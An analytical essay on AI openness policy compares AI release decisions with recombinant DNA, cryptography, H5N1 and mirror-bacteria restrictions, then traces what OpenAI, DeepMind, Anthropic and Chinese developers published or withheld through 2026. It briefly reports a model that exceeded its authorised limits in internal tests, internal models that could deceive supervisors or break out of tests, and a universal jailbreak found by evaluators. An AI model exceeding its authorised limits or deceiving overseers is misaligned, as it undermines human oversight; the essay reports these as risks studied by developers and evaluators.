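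The 35% figure can't apply to everything a developer shares. A developer can withhold its next set of weights by not uploading them, so if it has already protected its weights against theft, it needs little time to stop releasing them. But it has to allow for how other people will later modify the weights it releases, as a Stanford team did when it turned LLaMA into Alpaca. If outsiders could double a model's dangerous capability, the developer should stop releasing weights once its models reach 50% of the dangerous level.

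If the purpose is to protect a lead, the trigger for withholding methods has to come earlier. If a method takes four months to spread and the developer needs another six months to change its publication policy, the developer needs ten months' warning, so the trigger is 18% of the dangerous level. If the method takes seven months to spread, the trigger falls to about 11%. The trigger for methods also depends on a different capability, because a model's hacking ability is a better indicator of how dangerous it is to release the weights than of how valuable the training method is to a rival.

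A safety technique may become more valuable to other developers as models become more dangerous. If a technique helps stop AI agents from going beyond what their users authorised, withholding it once agents reach a dangerous level would keep it from other developers when they need it most. A better test, implied by Bostrom's exception for safety research, is how much the technique would help rivals build more capable systems. Developers may still need to withhold some details, such as which requests a misuse filter fails to catch.

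OpenAI made this kind of distinction with gpt-oss. It released the model's weights and outlined its worst-case study so that other developers could run similar tests, but it kept the weights of the modified versions private. If OpenAI had applied one rule to everything connected with the model, it would have had to release the dangerous versions or keep the tests to itself.

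## How other sciences moved from open publication to restriction

Researchers in other fields tried withholding some of their work and sharing the rest before AI developers did. In 1939, some physicists urged their colleagues to keep nuclear fission research secret. The other best-documented attempts come from biology and cryptography.

| Case | What prompted it | Who decided | What they held back | Whether it held | What it cost |
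|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A new way to combine DNA from different organisms | Biologists in the field | Certain experiments | Yes, for about seven months | Delay to those experiments |
| Cryptography, around 1980 | University researchers inventing strong codes | The US National Security Agency asked, and each author chose | Papers the agency objected to | No | A risk of discouraging useful research |
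| H5N1 bird flu, 2011–12 | Two teams making the virus spread between ferrets | A US advisory board, health officials and two journals | Methods and mutations | No, the board reversed its advice after four months | Late publication |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | A study of the harm they could do | Biologists, including one who had tried to make them | Work aimed at creating them | Too early to know | Little so far |

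### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. Some of them worried about what such bacteria might do outside the laboratory. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues, including James Watson, and they wrote an open letter, which the journal *Science* printed on 26 July. They asked researchers everywhere to halt only the experiments the group considered most dangerous until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments that involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

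Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed that work could go ahead if each experiment had suitable containment, such as a sealed laboratory or bacteria too weak to survive outside one. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued guidelines the following year.

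The biologists stopped doing certain experiments, but they didn't keep any results secret. Stanford University filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. A patent gives exclusive rights to a method in return for making it public, so Stanford could profit without hiding anything. The moratorium was also fairly easy to keep because it covered few experiments, a conference was due to review it, and a scientist who broke it could hardly have published the results without revealing the violation.

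### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

In the 1970s, Martin Hellman and other researchers at Stanford developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met set up a secret code over a line that others can overhear. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, so it had reason to worry about researchers publishing strong codes that anyone could use.

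The government's first interventions were clumsy. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that an NSA employee unofficially told an engineering society that a conference talk on the Stanford work might violate export law. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recounts that the government also invoked a 1951 secrecy law against an inventor named Davida, and that the patent office warned him not to disclose the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents.

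According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the NSA then asked researchers to submit their cryptography papers for voluntary review before publication, and obtained agreement to this. The law article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* later judged that the system had failed, and called for legislation. A weakness of voluntary review is that the researchers most willing to submit a paper are the ones most likely to have been careful anyway. The central idea was also public before the review began.

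The National Academy of Sciences' 1982 report concluded that security through secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm American security. Scientists, who generally like to publish, wrote the report, but they seem to have been right about cryptography, because public-key methods now protect ordinary payments and messages. Of the four cases, successful restriction would probably have harmed the public most in this one.

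### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Both produced mutated viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, a common model for human flu.

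Fouchier described his results at an influenza conference in Malta in September 2011, before anyone had tried to restrict them. His team later wrote in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012) that it had presented the data there, "although not in complete detail".

The BBC's *When should science be censored?* put the number of genetic changes at around five. Specialists at the conference knew what Fouchier's team had achieved, and roughly how, while *Science* still had his paper. Fouchier also explained the work to journalists there. Kawaoka had submitted his own paper to *Nature*.

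The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review both papers. The board had no legal power over publication, but it unanimously advised against publishing either paper in full. On 30 November it asked Science to delete details of the methods and mutations from Fouchier's paper, according to a statement by the journal's editor in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The government announced the advice on 20 December. In its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), NIH said the journals should print the general conclusions, and promised secure access to the rest for people with a legitimate need.

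Both journals held the papers back while officials tried to arrange this. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause work on H5N1 transmission between mammals for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that on 17 February a World Health Organization meeting of 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, backed extending the research pause and publishing the papers in full later.

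Officials never found a workable way to share the details with approved people only. When the board met again on 29 and 30 March, its members in effect had to choose between full publication and none, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. They now had revised manuscripts and new information, and they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

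The two sides disagreed about what Fouchier's paper showed. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority said the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that secrecy could damage cooperation with the countries where the virus was common. The minority thought the modified virus looked as harmful as the original and that others could misuse the paper soon. They also doubted that the paper would help surveillance much, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing systems were too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

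Michael Osterholm, a board member who objected, called the classified security briefing before the vote nearly useless. He complained that dropping the middle option only postponed the problem, because Fouchier had already found another mutation. NIH and the health secretary nevertheless accepted the board's advice in April. Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, nearly seven months after the board first asked for cuts.

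The second vote doesn't establish that the first decision was a mistake, because by March the board had better information and had also lost the option it originally preferred. Eighteen experts who had read the same manuscript couldn't agree on whether it described a lethal airborne virus. AI developers may find it just as hard to agree on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

The flu researchers' pause on experiments lasted much longer than the attempt to redact the papers, though many of the same people were involved in both. The board concluded that governments should deal with such risks early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready to print.

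### Stopping before the capability exists

Biologists acted much earlier over mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and living things consistently use one of them. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so such a bacterium might get past many defences in people, animals and plants.

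In December 2024 a group of scientists, including two Nobel laureates, described the danger of mirror life in *Science*. They recommended that nobody try to create it unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some early work had begun, but the JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) said that creating mirror life was at least a decade away. Kate Adamala, one of the group, had herself worked towards making mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

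The group that warned about mirror bacteria wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, since it is useful to basic science and doesn't directly lead to a living mirror cell. The restriction therefore gives up little useful research, and it disrupts no company or hospital because none depends on mirror bacteria yet. But the restraint hasn't been tested. People will be most tempted to break it when the last steps toward a mirror cell become easy, perhaps in the 2030s or later. Even this early restriction required some disclosure, because the group had to publish a warning about a weapon that few people had thought of.

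### US policy since 2025

The US government has since moved towards stopping dangerous experiments before they start. An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for some research on pathogens and called for new rules within months. The deadlines passed without new rules, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The rules came in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July.

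The policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means experiments that could seriously harm society, such as those that make a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment, or that create mirror organisms. Before applying for funding, researchers must declare in writing whether their project might fall under this definition. An independent panel reviews doubtful projects, normally within 90 days. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

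On publication, the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review. The main review of an H5N1 project would now come before the experiment, as the advisory board had wanted in 2012. Infectious disease experts told Infection Control Today that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026).

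The policy also has two large gaps. The government can only encourage institutions without federal funding to follow it, and says it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. The policy also exempts most purely computational research, even when someone uses software to design a new biological agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor the overlap of AI and biology, but the policy doesn't ban using AI in hazardous projects, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) pointed out.

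### Restricting the data that biological AI learns from

Some researchers would close part of that second gap by controlling training data. After a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent misuse of biological AI. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, proposed sorting datasets into five levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest access controls would apply to the few datasets that could most help a model with a dangerous task, such as predicting which changes make a virus more transmissible.

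NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests something similar for finished tools, with checks on users that depend on how risky the tool is. Both proposals would set up in advance a way for approved people to see material that others can't, which officials couldn't arrange during the H5N1 dispute.

The main objection is that in a new outbreak, the most urgently needed data would be in the most restricted class. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this objection, though its author admires both proposals. Researchers worldwide needed data on the new coronavirus immediately, and a week-long check would have been a serious delay. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) noted that the controls would also conflict with the US government's Genesis Mission, a plan to train AI on very large scientific datasets.

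### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Each of these disputes involved knowledge that could help people cause harm or prevent it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to work out which effect is larger. They asked whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers could use it. They asked the same two questions about defenders, and also how many people would look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

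A publication most helps attackers who could follow a method but couldn't have invented it. A capable state agency may discover the method without help, and an amateur may not understand the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what the researcher releases. A new insight mostly helps highly skilled groups, while code helps less skilled ones.

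Examples from other fields show that the effect of publishing dangerous information depends heavily on the available defences. When someone reports a flaw in a program, its maker can often write a fix and send it to every user within weeks. Attackers could well have found the flaw themselves, so publishing it after giving the maker some warning often improves security. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against nuclear weapons.

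OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, borrowing the term "responsible disclosure" from software security. Critics borrowed from the same field to argue that OpenAI should release everything quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe, responding to this argument, doubted that either side could rely on the comparison, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software update can't change people's habit of recognising one another by voice. A program that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls, and attackers could train their systems to evade it.

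They concluded, tentatively, that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of publication, so their conclusion doesn't show that secrecy is better on balance. Their doubts about software norms apply less well to hacking, a much larger concern now than in 2020, because software makers can fix the flaws that a model finds. OpenAI's plan to limit early access to Astra's cyber abilities resembles the advance warning that researchers give software makers. But a model can keep finding new flaws after the known ones are fixed.

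Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Bostrom's claim that today's research would have spread anyway holds if rivals would have rediscovered it. But if it would have spread because other developers publish, each developer can use the others as an excuse. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule makes sense for a whole field, but a single developer that follows it while everyone else publishes gives up the benefits of openness and delays hardly anyone.

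### How far the comparison fits AI companies

The advisory board could identify the passages it wanted removed from the H5N1 papers. This is rarely possible with AI methods because they are so general. Nobody could cut the part of DeepSeek's R1 recipe that helps with hacking and leave the rest useful. Cryptography is a closer comparison to AI, since a strong code serves banks and foreign spies equally well. Withholding a general method therefore has serious downsides, and much of the harm falls on people who would have used it harmlessly. Redaction is better suited to other things developers share, such as training datasets, from which they can remove the most dangerous portion.

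Companies also have different incentives from these scientists. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish and lost time when they couldn't, while Adamala argued against a project she had worked on. When scientists recommend a restriction that sets back their own work, others have some reason to believe them. A company can benefit from keeping a method from competitors, so its claim that the method is dangerous is weaker evidence unless outsiders can check it.

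The same incentive makes secrecy more likely to last. The NSA had trouble because authors were keen to publish the papers it wanted them to hold back, whereas OpenAI chose on its own to hide o1's reasoning.

Outsiders also have less influence over companies. NIH paid for both H5N1 projects, and the 2026 policy works mainly by threatening to withdraw public money. Frontier AI developers raise most of their money from investors and customers, so a government that wanted similar control would need a law. The government would also need a way to monitor developers, because a company can train a model privately and earn money from it without publishing the method.

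The biologists at Asilomar and those who warned about mirror bacteria wanted nobody to do the dangerous work. In Bostrom's argument, the aim of closing AI development is instead to let a careful leader continue while its rivals fall behind. Asilomar's success is evidence that researchers can agree to a short, narrow pause, but it offers much less support for a company's decision to keep building and stop publishing.

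## What frontier developers published and withheld, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research and share more of its safety work. It now publishes much less about how it builds its models. But it restricted its methods, weights and model access at different times, and in 2025 it partly reversed its restrictions on weights.

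| OpenAI model | Methods | Weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Published | Released in four stages | Anyone could download it |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Published | Withheld | Through OpenAI's servers |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Through OpenAI's servers |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Partly published | Released | Anyone could download it |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Largely withheld | Withheld | Through OpenAI's servers, with the most advanced cyber functions limited to a few testers |
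| Unnamed internal model (2026) | Withheld | Withheld | Nobody outside, though OpenAI published its mathematical results |

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI first acted on the prediction on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a given opening for a page or more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use such models to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It quoted the Charter, called the decision an experiment, and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

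OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people more time to discuss the consequences. In May it announced a staged release, in which it would put out larger and larger versions and watch how people used each one.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Withheld the three larger versions |
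| May | 355 million | Gave the two larger versions to partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | Had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

(These are OpenAI's later figures. It first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The partners found GPT-2's writing fairly convincing. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the model's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked some of the samples. In a later survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and the version with 774 million weights scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. This was an early marginal-risk comparison, and it had the usual weakness that the baseline rises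 with each release. The May version had scored 6.07, so the last two releases together raised the score by 0.84 points, more than four times the 0.19 points added by the last one.

OpenAI monitored for misuse of GPT-2 and found some discussion of using it for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The company acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat. It could also observe public use of only the smaller versions, since the full model wasn't public yet.

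Several groups reproduced GPT-2 within about six months, which is close to recent estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up. But in August nobody had yet publicly released a model of the same size. This was partly because some of the groups that could have done so, including the start-up Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, chose staged releases of their own. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was finishing its own staged release mainly to provide a test case.

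In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

Some critics of the GPT-2 decision called it a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others told MIT Technology Review that successful reproductions had made the secrecy pointless, while Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members included OpenAI, considered the staged release a useful experiment. A desire for publicity doesn't easily explain why OpenAI gave partners the full model to study its potential for misuse and then released it. But GPT-2 was worth less to a competitor by then, so OpenAI gave up little by releasing it.

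### OpenAI stops publishing its methods

In 2020, OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size, 175 billion weights, and the mix of text it learned from. OpenAI withheld the weights and let people use the model only through an online interface. An interface lets a company charge for each request and cut off anyone who misuses the model, so the decision fits a commercial motive and a safety motive equally well.

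In March 2023 OpenAI withheld its methods too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's exam results, including a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. It gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI reported that it could predict aspects of GPT-4's performance from training runs that used at most a thousandth of the computing power. Rivals learned from this that such predictions were possible, but not how to set up the training so that they worked. OpenAI also said it would share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of disclosure.

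Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed both reasons that week. "It's competitive out there," he told The Verge in an interview that Vice quoted, adding that many companies wanted to build the same thing. He described the secrecy as the field maturing. The Algorithmic Bridge, a commentary newsletter, interpreted his remarks as ranking competition first.

He also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," and gave as his reason that AI would at some point be extremely powerful (Fortune, 2023). This is a little odd, because in 2016 he had told Musk that OpenAI should share everything at first and close later. If early openness had been the right first phase of that plan, OpenAI would have had nothing to regret in 2023. Either he had come to think that the early publications did lasting harm, or he no longer thought of them as part of a plan.

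### Open weights again, with gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The release followed the success of DeepSeek's R1, which came out that January. Days after R1 appeared, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source. Two years earlier, Sutskever had said that OpenAI was wrong to have shared its research so openly.

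The release of gpt-oss fits a marginal-risk argument, since OpenAI's worst-case study had found that it added little to the dangers of existing open models. The release also cost OpenAI little commercially, because open models of similar ability were already available and two days later OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-5 without releasing its weights.

OpenAI didn't reopen its research in the same way. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reported that the company did not disclose the model's design, training data or cost per problem. OpenAI was thus withholding the methods behind its best model around the same time that it gave away a less capable one.

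### Google DeepMind's embargo and the Chinese releases

Google DeepMind had a stronger tradition of publishing. Scientists in 190 countries have used its protein-structure model AlphaFold2. But in April 2025, seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had tightened its vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer papers now, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The transformer is the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and OpenAI then used for its GPT models.

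A six-month embargo is a sensible compromise if withheld methods spread quickly. Suppose the time a method takes to reach rivals is random and averages four months. Permanent secrecy then gives the developer an average of four months alone with the method, and a six-month embargo gives it about 3.1 months (4 × (1 − exp(−6/4))). If the average is seven months, the embargo gives the developer about four months alone, compared with seven under permanent secrecy. DeepMind keeps much of the advantage of permanent secrecy, and other scientists still get the paper.

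Researchers said that DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. These decisions are harder to explain by safety concerns. A paper on weaknesses in a rival's model might conceivably help an attacker, but a paper showing that Google's model did badly on a test would mostly embarrass Google.

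In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors over the previous year. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* described the move as part of an overhaul of DeepMind's research strategy. Researchers who move from science to products may publish less even if nobody refuses them permission.

Chinese developers have mostly continued to release weights. DeepSeek also published R1's training recipe, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says that Chinese companies tend to release weights, with the fair caveat "for now, at least". It also reports leaked remarks in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. A company that is behind and short of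 chips has no lead to protect, and open weights can win it users and help from outside researchers. Its openness is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it were ahead.

### Restricted access in 2026

By 2026 the leading American companies already withheld weights and most methods, and they began to restrict who could use some models. The public first heard of Anthropic's Claude Mythos through a leak. Zvi wrote in his weekly newsletter, *AI #162*, that Anthropic believed the model was a step change in cyber capabilities and was keeping it internal until it was ready. Anthropic then gave a preview version to a limited group instead of the public.

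OpenAI made a different choice the same month and released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone, although the model was about as good at cyberattacks, and possibly slightly worse. OpenAI trained it to refuse dangerous cyber requests from ordinary users but let vetted users make them. The UK's AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

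In June the US government asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 and approved early access customer by customer. It had already blocked Anthropic's Fable over similar cyber risks. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this a de facto licensing regime with no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. Altman told the government that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that it would become less open through its own judgement, but the government made this decision.

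OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions in September. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The delay was short. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December, and Zvi's *AI #197* called it the latest frontier model.

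Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first. Two weeks later it announced a much stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which nobody outside the company could use yet. Zvi, in *AI #192*, attributed this to bad marketing. A company may delay access simply because the product isn't ready, or because it wants to announce a high score before a competitor does.

In November Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and some staff doubted that anyone could release them safely, according to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that Anthropic said it might hold back models even at a commercial cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve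 security. Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe. An internal model can still deceive its supervisors or break out of a test, and people outside the company will find it harder to notice.

### Publishing results from models nobody else can use

Companies have started to publish the output of models they have not released. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took, on average, as much computing power as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many proofs came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

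An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to publish such results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power used and the number of problems attempted, which give readers some idea of how often the model fails. It withheld the prompts and the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

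Publication let outsiders find mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. But nobody else can rerun the model to check whether it gets the same results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might also have wanted to look closer to AGI before its planned stock market launch. A published proof helps mathematicians whatever the motive, and it advertises the model without helping a rival build one.

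Anthropic privately showed a more sensitive result to several cryptographers and the US government in November, then published it on 30 November. The result was a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, a newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

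Before publication, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA, the encryption that much of the internet relies on. The companies kept quiet, and Ciaran Martin, formerly of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the situation "a clown show" in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) mostly blamed the people who speculated instead of waiting for the disclosure. Still, the rumours were believable partly because people knew the companies were withholding powerful models. Private review is a reasonable way to handle a dangerous result, but during the review outsiders can't tell whether the result is dangerous or nearly harmless.

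### Transparency scores and paper counts

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, models, risks and users. The 2023 edition covered ten companies, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition, the latest, averaged 40, which Stanford University (2025) called a significant decline from the year before. Aigazine reported that IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26.

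The averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed both the questions and the set of companies, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The relative positions of the six companies scored in all three editions are a better guide, though the new questions may have affected those too. Of those six, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top two, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. OpenAI, Google and xAI scored zero for basic information about their models.

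DeepSeek and Meta scored low even though both had released weights, and Stanford HAI concluded that openness doesn't guarantee transparency. Openness doesn't guarantee good safety practices either, since DeepSeek was one of three companies with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its work with outside testers.

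Counts of papers are less informative. John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford found that 52.4% of 317 private AI companies worth more than a billion dollars had never led a published paper. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. The study, which had not yet been peer reviewed, gives totals for 1998 to 2025, so it can't show when OpenAI began to publish less. A yearly count could also mislead, because it would count the GPT-4 report as one paper and the mathematics release as 722, though neither explains how to build the model.

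### Capability, competition or both

Competition was probably a bigger reason than danger for withholding methods. OpenAI stopped publishing its methods in March 2023, more than two years before it first treated a model as High capability. That is far longer than the ten to thirteen months' warning a developer might need to protect its methods. OpenAI couldn't know in 2023 when a model would reach that threshold, which justifies some extra margin. But it cited competition in the GPT-4 report, when it could have mentioned only safety.

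What a developer chooses to withhold is also evidence of its motives. With GPT-2, OpenAI published the method and held back the weights, as a developer mainly worried about misuse would. With GPT-4, it sold access widely and hid the training details, which are most useful to well-funded rivals. A company following Bostrom's argument would hide the same details to keep a lead for safety work, so it is hard to distinguish that motive from a commercial one until the company has to decide whether to slow down. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that it will slow down, though the decision came three and a half years after the GPT-4 report.

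Restrictions on access have followed capability more closely. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to models that were unusually good at cyberattacks, and gave up sales by doing so. But capability can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic did not release Mythos, and Chinese developers release weights as soon as they have them.

It is easier to tell whether developers keep secrets for commercial reasons when the information is worth money but harmless. Once Meta's Llama 3 405B matched GPT-4 in 2024, disclosing GPT-4's size and training compute could hardly have helped anyone build something newly dangerous, but OpenAI still kept them secret. The papers DeepMind withheld because they made Google's models look bad are a similar case, if the Financial Times' sources described them accurately.

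Publishing safety work that earns a company nothing would be evidence in the other direction, and would also bear on the second half of the Charter's prediction. OpenAI gave away its detector for GPT-2's text and described its worst-case tests of gpt-oss so that other developers could copy them. But in 2025 it published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch, according to Fortune (2025). Google had promised governments that it would report on its models' risks, then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its tests. Fortune (2025) reported that a six-page card followed three weeks later. Model cards contain little that rivals could copy, so fear of a race is a weak reason to delay one. A company in a hurry to launch may not have finished the card in time.

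Anthropic's handling of Mythos is probably the best evidence of a safety motive, because the company withheld the model from the public while OpenAI was selling a similar one. But a shortage of computing power might also lead a company to limit a large model to a few customers. Internal records from before the decision would help settle why Anthropic withheld it. Outsiders have seen very few such records, and the 2016 emails about becoming less open became public because of a court case between OpenAI and one of its founders.

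## Whether a promise to change openness later can be believed

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal records, so they have to judge its promises partly by what the developer will probably want when the time comes to keep them. A developer could sincerely plan to stop being open once its systems become dangerous, and still prefer to stay open when they do. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan is best for its maker when it is announced but not when it has to be carried out.

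### Why sincere promises fail

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper about economic policy that uses patents as one example. A government wants companies to pay for research, so it promises them the sole right to sell what they invent. Once an invention exists, the company has already spent the money, and the public would gain more if anyone could copy it. A government that always does what looks best from that point on will therefore cancel the patent. Companies expect this and won't pay for the research, so everyone ends up worse off than if the government had been unable to cancel the patent.

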